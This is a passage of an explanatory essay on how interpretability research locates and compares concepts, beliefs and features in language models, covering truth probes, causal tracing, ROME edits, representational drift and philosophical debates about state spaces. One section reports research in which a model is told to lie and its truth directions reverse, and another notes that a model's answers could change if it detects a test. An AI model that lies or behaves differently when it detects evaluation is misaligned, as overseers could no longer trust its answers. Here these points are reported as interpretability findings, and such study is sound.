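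Interventions even let us ask Clouseau's question about a model. If a model concludes that the butler is lying, researchers can remove the information about the hotel from its activations and see whether it still reaches this conclusion. The test isn't perfect, as another example from Ramsey and colleagues shows. Alice goes to her office because she wants to talk to her research assistant, but she would have gone anyway to send some e-mail. Removing the desire that moved her wouldn't have changed what she did. To identify the cause, researchers would also have to trace what each desire contributed before removing anything.

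Beliefs remain harder to find than concepts. Most directions researchers have found track a property, such as whether a text is in French. A model could have directions for kangaroos and for marsupials without believing that kangaroos are marsupials. If a model does believe this, the belief could only be in the weights when the model isn't processing anything about kangaroos. To answer Ramsey and colleagues fully, researchers would have to show that they can remove the belief from the weights and leave the rest of the model's knowledge intact, as Henry lost only his belief about the keys.

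The separable directions therefore weaken the argument considerably for concepts, but much less for lasting beliefs. The original claim concerned only networks without separate items, so the directions don't refute it, but they suggest that language models are not entirely of this kind.

### Starting from behaviour

Finding a separable direction wouldn't establish that a model has a belief, either. Friedman and Duede argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) that current methods of mapping internal states to beliefs, desires and intentions are too fragile. Researchers using these methods list requirements, then look for an internal state that meets them. For example, a belief should usually be true, fit with the model's other beliefs, work the same way across different subjects, and guide what the model does.

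The main candidate for belief is a "truth direction", along which the activations for true and false statements separate. Some early probes for truth worked on affirmative statements but, Millière and Buckner report, did worse than chance on their negations. Later work found two directions, one for truth in general and one that also depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negative.

Even a probe that handles negation might track something other than truth, such as whether experts widely believe a statement. The model might also accept a statement without believing it. For example, a defence lawyer may take her client's innocence for granted in court, but not when she decides whether to lend him money. Acceptance varies with what is at stake, whereas belief is supposed to respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts. Telling them apart therefore requires varying both the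 stakes and the evidence. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can distinguish the two, because it isn't clear what the training data should look like.

Friedman and Duede raise a similar problem about intentions. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it can settle on a final word in advance, but another candidate may still influence the line. Iwan Williams took this influence as evidence against Claude having the kind of commitment people have when they intend something. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a plan B in mind and let it affect how they carry out plan A. We can't tell which comparison is right from the finding about Claude's internal states.

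Their alternative is to start from what a model does in many settings, with different prompts, earlier conversations and available tools. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, where critics of a narrow focus on circuits doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. The tests should also be severe, meaning that a model without the ability would almost certainly fail them.

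Friedman and Duede discuss an experiment in which researchers asked models for their views on questions such as a ban on single-use plastics, then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the subject, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that we can learn from this result without deciding whether the models have beliefs.

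Friedman and Duede's criticism is strong against claims that depend on one probe and one set of examples. It is weaker as a reason to put behaviour first, because researchers could vary the stakes and read the truth direction each time. These readings might reveal more than the model's answers, which could change if the model detects a test. Friedman and Duede allow for such work, since they want to combine internal methods with tests of behaviour. They also accept that a result in one setting may not hold in another.

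### The same behaviour from different mechanisms

Tests of behaviour can miss differences in how speakers understand a language. Evans illustrated this with an example that Russin and colleagues also discuss. A language has ten names and ten predicates, and therefore 100 sentences. One speaker knows the 20 words and a rule for combining them, while another has memorised the meanings of all 100 sentences. Both understand the whole language, so we can't tell them apart by asking about its sentences.

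Evans's solution was to look at a wider range of behaviour. If both speakers learn a sentence with a new name, "z is F", the speaker with the rule can understand ten new sentences ("z is F", "z is G" and so on), but the other understands only the sentence they were taught.

Ned Block imagined a machine that converses intelligently by looking up its replies in a gigantic table of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner note that language models don't literally work this way, because they produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorise only so much. A thousand nouns and a thousand verbs can form a billion sentences of the form noun, verb, noun. A table would need an entry for each sentence, whereas a system with a rule for combining words would need only the rule and the 2,000 words. But a model with limited memory could still rely on shortcuts that happen to have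 worked in every test so far.

A defender of the ability view can say that two systems with exactly the same abilities have the same concepts, whatever their mechanisms. Block would disagree, since he thought his machine would have no intelligence even though it could hold a conversation. Even if the defender is right, knowing the mechanism is often the best way to predict what a system would do in cases nobody has tried, which is part of its ability. For example, someone who discovered that a speaker of Evans's language was using a rule could predict how she would deal with a new name before teaching her one.

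Studying the mechanism can also show that a system has an ability when its behaviour suggests otherwise. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that language models can form a circuit for syllogisms that works the same way whatever the premises are about. Other parts of the model can override this circuit when the conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. The resulting wrong answers are better explained by this interference than by the model never having learned the rule. Similarly, a person who can do long division may fail to do it while someone is shouting numbers at them.

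## When a concept can be said to have a location

If a concept is an ability of a whole model, it may seem odd to ask which layer it is in. Researchers ask this all the time, though, and their experiments do find differences between layers. Someone who says that a concept is located at X, where X might be a layer, a neuron or a direction, could mean any of four things:

- X contains the information, in a form that a probe can read.
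- Changing X changes the model's behaviour.
- The model needs X for the behaviour.
- X is enough for the behaviour, even when the rest of the model lacks the information.

### A network with a spare copy

Suppose a small network should output 1 for French text and 0 for English text. Units A, B and C are all 1 for French and 0 for English. Unit D is always 0, and unit G is always 1. The network computes

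output = G × max(A, B, D)

which gives the right answer every time. C has no effect on the output.

To find out whether the network needs a unit, we can set it to 0 on a French text and see whether the output is still 1. To find out whether a unit is enough, we can run an English text and give only that unit the value it has for French. The results are:

| Unit | Readable | Changing it can change the output | Needed | Enough |
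|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | yes |
| B | yes | yes | no | yes |
| C | yes | no | no | no |
| D | no | yes | no | no |
| G | no | yes | yes | no |

The network can lose either A or B, because B is a copy of A. D never varies, so no probe could read the language from it, but setting it to 1 makes the network treat English as French. G is the only single unit the network can't do without, and it isn't specific to French. Someone who removed one unit at a time would therefore find G and miss A and B. The pair of A and B passes all four tests, so if French has a location in this network, it is that pair.

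Real networks also have spare copies of concepts, so a single successful experiment rarely establishes where a concept is located. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about circuits, the groups of components that researchers think produce a behaviour.

### Tracing the Space Needle

The longest dispute about location concerns facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Each layer of a transformer adds two things to the residual stream. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and its MLP, a small network inside the layer, processes each token's activation separately. Meng and colleagues wanted to know which of these mattered, at which layer and at which token. Their method, causal tracing,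 has three steps:

1. Run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all the activations.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the input embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its saved value, and measure how much the probability rises.

This resembles the test for whether a unit is enough, since everything else starts from the noisy subject. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLPs' contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. There was also a strong effect in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, because the model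 has to produce its answer there.

Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention later carries them to the end of the prompt. To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME, which treats a weight matrix *W* in one MLP as a memory. A vector *k* stands for the subject, and *Wk* stands for what the model recalls about it. ROME finds a vector *v* that would make the model answer "Paris", then changes *W* so that *Wk* = *v*.

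For example, suppose the Space Needle has *k* = (1, 0), and *W* turns this into (2, 0), which leads to "Seattle". If (0, 2) would lead to "Paris", ROME can change the answer to "Paris" by adding (−2, 2) to the first column of *W*. A subject with the vector (0, 1) uses only the second column, so the edit doesn't affect it. The vectors of real subjects overlap, so ROME also uses statistics from Wikipedia text to limit the damage to other facts.

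In a test with 7,500 false statements, the edited model preferred the new answer to the old one essentially every time, and 96.4% of the time when the researchers rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the model preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit. Edits were most successful at the last token of the subject, and they carried over best to other wordings at around layer 18, within the region that Meng and colleagues had found by tracing. They took this as confirmation, but they also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at one layer doesn't show that the model had stored the fact there.

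### Editing where the fact isn't

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, but Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) looked at individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. If tracing finds where a fact is, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts with a large tracing effect at that layer. They tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already got right. Edits usually changed layers 4 to 9 of this model, but tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

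At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Layer choice accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how much an edit raised the probability of the new answer, and adding the tracing effect brought this to 94.8%.

These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the layer accounted for 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link was strongest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is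 the task most like tracing. These experiments used short English prompts and two models that are now old and small.

Hase and colleagues hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit at layer 6 can write "Paris" strongly enough to override "Seattle", even if the model normally adds "Seattle" at layer 17. In the small network, setting D to 1 does the same thing. Tracing therefore shows which activations are enough to bring an answer back, but these need not be where an edit can replace it.

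### What the replies and later work add

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that tracing leads editors to the wrong components. It distinguishes components that look up a fact and add it to the residual stream from components that later extract the answer. Edits guided by tracing changed a larger share of the extracting components' weights, which, according to the paper, makes the edits less robust. If so, knowing a location could still help an editor, provided it was the location of the lookup. However, edits made without localisation had the same bias, so the problem isn't specific to tracing.

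Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar gap for truthfulness. Following earlier researchers, they chose the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads where probes best distinguished truthful from false answers. Adding a truthful direction at those heads made the model's answers more truthful. The same kind of edit at 16 random heads had much less effect, which looks like good evidence that the chosen heads are special.

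But the comparison used a crude edit. When Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the chosen set, and nearly as well as training with no restriction on the heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were just as effective on their own, and none of the five had a high probe score, so they resemble unit D. An optimised edit can itself add information about truthful answers, so it shows what a head can be made to do, not necessarily what it normally does.

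The results of tracing and editing match better for broad regions than for single layers. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of always predicting the next one. Tracing, removing MLPs and a gradient-based method all pointed to early-to-middle MLPs at the last token of the subject, as in ordinary language models. Edits also worked best in roughly this region, but the best layers for editing didn't exactly match the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose their layers by trial. Even at a good location, edits to the masked models became much less reliable as the new answer grew longer. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) also stops using tracing to guide editing and chooses layers from gradients instead.

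The layer to which a fact is traced can depend on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the answer "Paris" to layer 16 when the prompt was "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 when it was "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 when it was "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". A general rule may have no single site. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in GPT-J, tracing effects peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and verbal descriptions of rules, and in layers 13 to 15 for instances of the rules. The location can also depend on the model's training. *Moir* (2026) reports that the peak for facts in one model, Qwen3, moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning.

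There is therefore good evidence for locating simple facts in early-to-middle MLPs, at the last token of the subject, when results are averaged over many short prompts. For the single fact of where the Eiffel Tower is, "layer 16" is a poor answer, since two rewordings of the prompt were enough to change the layer.

### The same concept, another direction

The direction for a concept can differ between layers, so "the French direction" is incomplete without a layer number.

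Suppose that at layer 10, the activations of French texts differ from those of English texts by (1, 0) on average. The next ten layers add (0, 3) to the activations of French texts only, so the average difference at layer 20 is (1, 3), about 72° from the original direction. Steering at layer 20 with the direction from layer 10 would change only a small part of this difference. But the later layers added to the original difference without erasing any of it, so a reading along (1, 0) is still higher for French by 1.

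Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured such changes for 17 concepts, including negation, sarcasm and deception. The first version, from May 2026, covered 23 language models, and the August revision covered 29. For each concept, Henry used about 250 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair meant to express the concept and the other not. The concept's direction at each layer was the difference between the average activations of the two groups. Henry also calculated how far apart the groups were at each layer relative to the spread within them, then divided the layers into regions at the low points of this measure. On average, a concept had 2.21 regions in each model.

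The mean cosine between a concept's direction on entering a region and on leaving it was 0.285, or an angle of about 73°. Imprecise estimates probably don't explain this difference. When Henry estimated the same direction twice, from separate halves of the sentence pairs, the cosine between the two estimates was about 0.97 in most of the models checked. That figure somewhat overstates the precision of the estimates, because it came from the layers where the groups were furthest apart, and estimates at the start of a region are noisier.

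More seriously, the mean cosine depends on how the regions are divided. Regions that span more layers tend to have lower cosines (a correlation of −0.53), since the direction has more layers over which to turn. Different divisions would therefore change the mean even if the models stayed the same. Even with the same divisions, giving equal weight to every region instead of every combination of concept and model raises the mean to 0.342. The largest change between neighbouring layers hardly depends on the region's length, and it was still substantial, with an average cosine of about 0.62. The angles also depend on the choice of inner product, although no choice could make two different directions the same.

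Removing a concept's direction just after a region ended reduced the separation between the two groups at the final layer by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction. So the direction matters, but these particular layers may not. Henry found that they did better than other layers at a similar depth in only 53.3% of cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. The experiment measured only what was readable at the final layer, not whether the models behaved differently.

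### Lies and long conversations

A direction can also depend on what the model is doing. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. At each layer, they computed one direction per instruction, the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. They compared the two directions within each layer, whereas Henry compared directions across layers. The honest and lying directions were roughly parallel at first, began to diverge at around layer 9, and were nearly opposite in later layers.

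The same pattern appeared when the model had to say whether an object was on the left or right from another person's point of view. It didn't appear when the model was simply wrong about a fact. In those cases, true and false statements were harder to separate, and their activations formed curves with no single well-defined direction.

The reversal may occur because later layers represent the answer the model is about to give. Yang and colleagues used only runs in which the model followed the instruction, so in the lying runs it called true statements false. If later layers represent that answer, the difference between true and false statements will reverse there, even if no direction for truth has changed. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because runs in which the model tried and failed to lie didn't match the honest runs along the true–false direction. Even so, a "factuality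 direction" from a late layer may track something other than the facts.

Yang and colleagues also copied average activations from the lying runs into the honest ones. Copying them into a handful of attention heads was enough to shift both the answers and the directions towards lying, while copying them into random heads had almost no effect. They point out that this suggests the behaviour and the rotation have a common cause, but not that the rotation causes the behaviour.

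Directions can change over a conversation too. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that models may represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. This happened with information relevant to the conversation, but mostly not with generic information. Steering along the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. A probe that works on single statements may therefore give wrong readings late in a conversation, even at the layer it was trained on.

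### What the four views make of location

If a concept is a direction, its location is a layer and a vector. Since the residual stream carries information forward, the location will often be a range of layers. Henry's results suggest that the vector would have to change across this range. A concept such as French would then be a series of directions, and we would need to explain what makes them all directions for French.

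If features are units of an analyst's description, their locations also depend partly on that description. Henry's regions are an example, since dividing the same curve differently would give a concept more or fewer regions. But once an analyst has chosen a layer and a vector, they don't decide whether removing the vector changes the output.

On the view that content comes from information and use, a concept is located wherever its vehicles are. In the small network, A and B would each represent French, because each carries the information and the network uses both. C carries the information, but the network doesn't use it, and D and G don't carry it. A concept can therefore be in two places, and causal abstraction has to allow for this by matching the variable for French to A and B together.

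A defender of the ability view can object that asking where a concept is located is a category mistake. Ryle, who made the term famous, gave the example of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is, assuming that it is one more building. On the ability view, asking which layer contains the concept of French is the same kind of mistake, because abilities aren't in layers.

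The best reply is that an ability has a basis, and the basis can have a location even if the ability doesn't. To restore a car's ability to reverse, a mechanic looks in the gearbox. Likewise, if a model's ability to use French depends on a few attention heads in layer 12, those heads have a location, even though layer 12 doesn't have the concept.

The reply also makes claims about location harder to establish. A car can't reverse without fuel, but nobody would call the fuel tank the basis of reversing, because an empty tank also stops the car going forwards. Similarly, to claim that a model's French is located in layer 12, a researcher would have to show that damaging that layer harms the model's French but leaves its German mostly intact.

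The basis also has to support the whole ability, not just one use of it. Meng and colleagues note that after an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", changing "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes a second edit. The site of one edit is therefore at most the basis for part of what the model can do with the Space Needle. An ability might also depend on nearly every part of a network, in which case the claim that its basis is in layer 12 would be meaningful but false.

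To be checkable, a claim about location should name the layer, the token position, the inputs, the method and the control. "The concept of French is in layer 12" could become:

> We cut the last word from 1,000 French sentences. We then estimated the French direction at layer 12 and removed it from that layer's activation at the last remaining token. This lowered the probability of a French next word by at least 50 percentage points on average. The probability fell by less than 5 points when we instead removed layer 12's formality direction, or when we estimated the French direction at layer 5 or layer 20 and removed it from that same layer. When we removed layer 12's French direction on German sentences, the probability of a German next word fell by less than 5 points.

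This is a claim about what the model depends on. It would be false if the model had a spare copy of the information, as the small network does. The researcher would then have to find the second copy and remove both.

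## When a feature before and after training is the same feature

Someone who says that fine-tuning moved the concept of French is comparing two networks, one from before training and one from after, and needs a way to match up their internal states.

### The same network in other coordinates

If fine-tuning swaps two numbers in every activation, and the weights to match, the direction for French changes but the network's output doesn't. Rotations can have the same effect. Suppose a layer produces the activation *a*, and the next layer reads it by multiplying it by the weight matrix *W*. We can rotate every activation, so that *a* becomes *Ra*, and replace *W* with *WR*⁻¹, which undoes the rotation. The next layer then computes

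(*WR*⁻¹)(*Ra*) = *Wa*

The network still computes the same numbers as before, although every direction at this layer has rotated. In a sense the concept of French has moved, but we learn nothing from this about what the network does.

Transformers also contain steps that aren't matrix multiplications, and the rotation has to be compatible with these too. One of them is normalisation, which rescales each activation before a layer reads it. In its simplest form, a common type called RMSNorm divides the activation by its length, which turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). If we first rotate (3, 4) by 90°, we get (−4, 3), which RMSNorm turns into (−0.8, 0.6). This is (0.6, 0.8) rotated by 90°, so the order of rotation and normalisation doesn't matter. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, use this fact to prove that one can rotate the whole residual stream of a transformer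 that uses RMSNorm without changing its outputs, provided that every weight matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it is changed to match.

Most versions of RMSNorm also multiply each coordinate by a learned number, called its gain. A general rotation is exact only after these gains are folded into the neighbouring weights. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that if the gains stay in place and differ from each other, the only exact rotations and reflections are those that reorder the coordinates or flip their signs. LayerNorm, an older type of normalisation, allows even fewer, because it first subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1).

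Other parts of a transformer have their own exact changes. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, sort many of them into classes, and Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, describe the rescaling of ReLU units:

| Part of the network | Exact change | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | any rotation | RMSNorm, with the gains folded into the weights |
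| Residual stream | reordering coordinates, flipping any of their signs | RMSNorm, with the gains left in place |
| Residual stream | reordering coordinates, flipping all signs together | LayerNorm left as it is |
| Hidden units of an MLP | reordering | the same function applies to each unit separately |
| Hidden units of an MLP | doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights, or the same with any positive factor | ReLU |
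| Values inside an attention head | any invertible matrix | the head's output weights absorb the inverse |

Sweeney showed that ignoring such changes can stop an adapter, a small set of extra weights, from working. With the adapter, a language model classified the sentiment of film reviews with 94.5% accuracy. Sweeney then reordered the model's coordinates and flipped some of their signs, which left the model's function the same, and moved the adapter to this new version. Accuracy was 94.4% when Sweeney adjusted the adapter for both changes, but fell to 52.3%, no better than the model without an adapter, when the adjustment covered the new order but not the signs.

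### Why checkpoints of one run are easier to compare

A network starts training with random weights, which help determine what each coordinate and unit ends up doing. There is therefore no reason to expect unit 17 to do the same thing in two networks with different starting weights. Two checkpoints of one run, however, share their starting weights and differ only by many small updates.

The training objective doesn't push the coordinates to rotate, either. Kunin and colleagues show that the gradient, which determines the updates in basic training methods, is at right angles to any smooth change of the weights that leaves the loss the same. Rotating the whole residual stream is such a change. This probably helps explain why coordinates last through a run, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Kunin and colleagues also show that the finite steps of real training break the exact conservation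 laws that would otherwise hold.

In Sweeney's comparisons, 96.2% to 100% of residual-stream coordinates kept the same positions in models fine-tuned from the same base. For models from separate pretraining runs, attempts to match all the coordinates one to one failed on new text. Only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates matched the same coordinate in the other model across different sets of prompts.

So it makes sense to compare a direction before fine-tuning with one after it, but little sense to compare the raw directions of two separately trained networks. Even with shared coordinates, though, a feature can move to different neurons. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed 169 pieces of Python grammar, such as the keyword "for", through the pretraining of one model. The neurons that responded most to each piece were still changing at the last checkpoint, long after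 performance had stabilized on the pieces Wilam could test. Neuroscientists call this representational drift, which *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines as a change in a task's neural representations without a change in performance.

### Dogs and wolves

Suppose a layer of a toy network has just two neurons. Before fine-tuning, a text about dogs produces the activation (2, 1), and a text about wolves produces (0, 3). The direction for "dog" is (1, 0). A neuron in the next layer reads along the same direction, so it receives 2 for dogs and 0 for wolves. We can then fine-tune the network in two ways:

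| | "Dog" direction and its reader | Dog text | Reading | Wolf text | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 2 | (0, 3) | 0 |
| After a turn | (0, 1) | (−1, 2) | 2 | (−3, 0) | 0 |
| After adding wolves | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 2 | (2, 3) | 2 |

In the first case, everything turned by 90°, including the weights of the reader. The cosine between the old and new directions is 0, but the reader receives the same numbers, so the feature functions as before. In the second case, the direction and its reader did not move, so the cosine is 1, but the feature now responds to wolves as strongly as to dogs. Someone who checked only the cosine would report a complete change in the first network and no change in the second.

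### Rules for calling two features the same

As Barez and colleagues put it, a feature found at one checkpoint has no automatic counterpart at another. Researchers have to choose an identity criterion, and there are at least four to choose from:

- Same direction: the two vectors have a cosine close to 1.
- Same activation pattern: the two features are active on the same inputs, and equally strongly.
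- Same use: activity in the two features has the same effect on later computation and the output.
- Same probe after a matching map: someone fits a function that carries the new activations into the old space, and a probe from the old checkpoint then still works.

The turned feature fails the first test and passes the others. The feature that now includes wolves passes the first test but fails the second. It passes the third because an activity of 2 still sends 2 to the reader. The output for wolf texts may have changed a lot, but only because the feature is now active on them.

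Whether it passes the fourth test depends on the map. The linear map (*x*, *y*) → (1.5*x* − *y*, *y*) takes the new dog activation (2, 1) to (2, 1) and the new wolf activation (2, 3) to (0, 3). These are exactly the old activations, so the old probe would again find dogs and no wolves. The probe would be correct, because the second neuron still distinguishes dogs from wolves and the map uses this information, but the network's own reader doesn't use it. If we allow only rotations and reflections, no map can hide the change, because these preserve distances and the distance between the dog and wolf activations fell from 2.8 to 2 during fine-tuning.

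The choice of allowed maps therefore matters here as much as it does in causal abstraction. Researchers also have to test the map on inputs they didn't use to fit it, because two texts in two dimensions are nearly always easy to match.

A map between checkpoints can rebuild activations inaccurately and still preserve most of what the model needs for its prediction. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) fitted maps from earlier checkpoints of seven language models to the final ones. They used the maps to rebuild the final model's activations from part of the earlier model's, then ran the final model on the result. The typical squared error was about as large as if they had replaced every activation with the average one, yet accuracy fell by a median of only 2.7 percentage points. This doesn't prove that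 the earlier checkpoint had the same features, because the scores cover only one token per text and a trained map may supply some of the information itself.

The four views of concepts favour different criteria. If a concept is a direction, the first criterion is the obvious choice, but a change of coordinates would then count as a change of concept unless researchers correct for it. If content comes from information and use, a feature persists if its activation pattern and use do, even if its vector changes direction. If features are units of an analyst's description, the answer depends partly on whether the analyst describes both checkpoints with one dictionary or two. On the ability view, the concept persists if the model can still do the same things with French, and checking this doesn't require matching activations.

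### Five things that "shift" can mean

A report that a concept shifted during training could mean any of the following, or several at once:

1. The vehicle turned, as when the direction for "dog" went from (1, 0) to (0, 1).
2. The activation pattern changed, as when the feature began to respond to wolves.
3. The use changed. For example, the reader's weights might go from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), so that dog texts lower a score they used to raise.
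4. The strength changed. Dog texts might give a reading of 4 instead of 2.
5. A feature appeared or vanished.

The word "drift" is just as ambiguous. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) measures drift as a change of direction, using the cosine between each feature's vector at a checkpoint and its final vector. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) measures it as a change of strength. It keeps one sparse autoencoder fixed while the model trains, and defines a feature's drift as its average activity at the end of training minus its average at the start.

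A fixed dictionary makes the numbers comparable, but it can make the first kind of change look like the fourth or fifth. In the turned network, the old direction (1, 0) gives a reading of −1 for the dog text. A latent's activity can't be negative, so a latent with that vector would be inactive on this text, and training would appear to have suppressed the dog feature. Strength also depends on coordinates. If a ReLU unit becomes twice as active and its outgoing weights halve, its contribution to the rest of the network stays the same.

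Whether a feature has vanished depends on the criterion for calling two features the same. The same-direction criterion implies that the turn removed one dog feature and created another, whereas the other three imply that the network had a single dog feature throughout.

Changes of use are easy to confuse with changes in the activation, because the output depends on both. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, give an example from early in the training of Pythia-1B. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", the model preferred "is", which is wrong. But when they took the same activation and scored the vocabulary with the fully trained model's output weights, it preferred "are". The activation already carried usable information about the plural, and the weights that read it hadn't caught up. (This swap also relies on the two checkpoints sharing much of their coordinate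 system.)

They write the change in a word's score between two checkpoints as a sum, where *h* is the final activation and *w* holds the weights for that word:

change in score = Δ*h* · *w* + *h* · Δ*w* + Δ*h* · Δ*w*

The first term is the effect of changing only the activation, the second is the effect of changing only the weights, and the third comes from both changing together. The equation is always true, but its terms can mislead when coordinates turn. For the dog text in the turned network, the terms are −3, −1 and 4. They correctly add up to zero, but someone who looked only at the first would think the network had stopped recognising dogs.

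### Churchland's state spaces

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem decades before anyone compared checkpoints of language models. Paul Churchland proposed that a network's activation space captures meaning, with similar concepts in nearby positions, a view that became known as state-space semantics. In 1992, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked how this could work for two different minds. They argued that positions are comparable only within the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions mean the same thing, so the theory assumed the sameness of meaning it was supposed to explain.

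Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that we can compare two networks without matching their dimensions. We can calculate the distance between every pair of inputs in each network, then correlate the two lists of distances. This works even if the networks have different numbers of neurons, and rotations don't affect the result. In the toy example, the distance between dogs and wolves stays the same after the rotation but not after the change that brings in wolves.

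They tested the method on small networks that sorted 627 measurements of coloured samples into five colours. The measurements came in four formats, meant to resemble the senses of different species. Networks with the same format but different starting weights had correlations above 0.87. Between networks with different formats, the correlations were still above 0.8 for three of the formats and somewhat lower for the fourth, in which the input was just the sample's number in a list. This shows that networks can develop similar spaces without sharing coordinates. It is weaker evidence that they would do so in general, because all the networks had to learn the same five categories, and the distances in two of the formats were already nearly identical.

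Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, objected that Laakso and Cottrell had compared the wrong spaces. A dimension of a neural space is the activity of a neuron, while a dimension of a semantic space is a property, such as nose width in a space of faces. Even if two neural spaces matched perfectly, showing that they have the same content would require a further argument that matching regions mean the same thing.

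This objection seems right about content, since the same circle of activations could stand for weekdays or musical notes. Laakso and Cottrell avoid such mismatches by labelling each activation with the input that produced it, but then the content depends partly on the inputs and not on distances alone. The objection matters less if we only want to know whether training changed the arrangement of a network's activations, because we can run both checkpoints on the same texts and compare the arrangements.

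Fodor and Lepore also doubted that similarity could replace identity, because two similar things may differ in the one respect that matters. For example, a landscape with a hungry tiger in it may be very similar to one without a tiger.

### Similarity scores for whole layers

Later researchers developed Laakso and Cottrell's idea into standard tools. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) compares brains with computer models by how much the responses of each differ between pairs of stimuli, which avoids having to match neurons to units. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is a widely used measure for neural networks. Linear CKA subtracts the average activation, calculates the dot product between the activations for every pair of inputs in each network, and compares the two resulting tables. A score of 1 means that the tables are the same up to scale.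 Rotating one network's activations doesn't affect the score.

These measures summarise a whole layer, so they can miss a change in one feature. Suppose that 10% of texts are about dogs and 1% are about wolves, and that the second neuron varies independently of both with a variance of 3. If the dog feature starts responding to wolves as strongly as to dogs, linear CKA between the two checkpoints is still about 0.998. A high score also doesn't show that two systems work the same way. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that contradictory findings about brains and artificial networks could come from assuming that it does.

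A more informative method is to compare activations for the same image at different checkpoints and for different images at the same checkpoint, as *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) does for small networks that learn one task after another. If the activations for each image change between checkpoints but the relations between images stay the same, the whole space has probably rotated. If those relations change too, rotation can't be the whole explanation.

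### A changed concept or a changed belief

Suppose a model calls wolves dogs after fine-tuning. Its concept of a dog might have widened, or it might have kept the old concept and gained a false belief that wolves are dogs. The philosopher W. V. Quine denied that there is a principled distinction between statements that are true because of what words mean and statements that are true because of how the world is. If he was right, there may be no principled distinction between a change of concept and a change of belief either.

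Donald Davidson made a related point about understanding other people, using the example of a friend who sees a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, a similar boat with its second mast further back. Your friend may have misjudged where the mast is, or may use the word "yawl" differently from you. You would normally choose the interpretation that makes the best sense of everything else your friend says and does. But Davidson held that no general principle or evidence can force us to decide that the difference lies in someone's beliefs rather than their concepts.

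Fodor and Lepore raise the problem for state spaces by comparing two people's concepts of Nebraska. One person believes that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and the other has never heard of Guadalajara, so the first person's space has a dimension that the second's lacks. Fodor and Lepore ask how many such differences two people can have while their concepts of Nebraska remain similar, and they point out that describing concepts as vectors doesn't answer the question.

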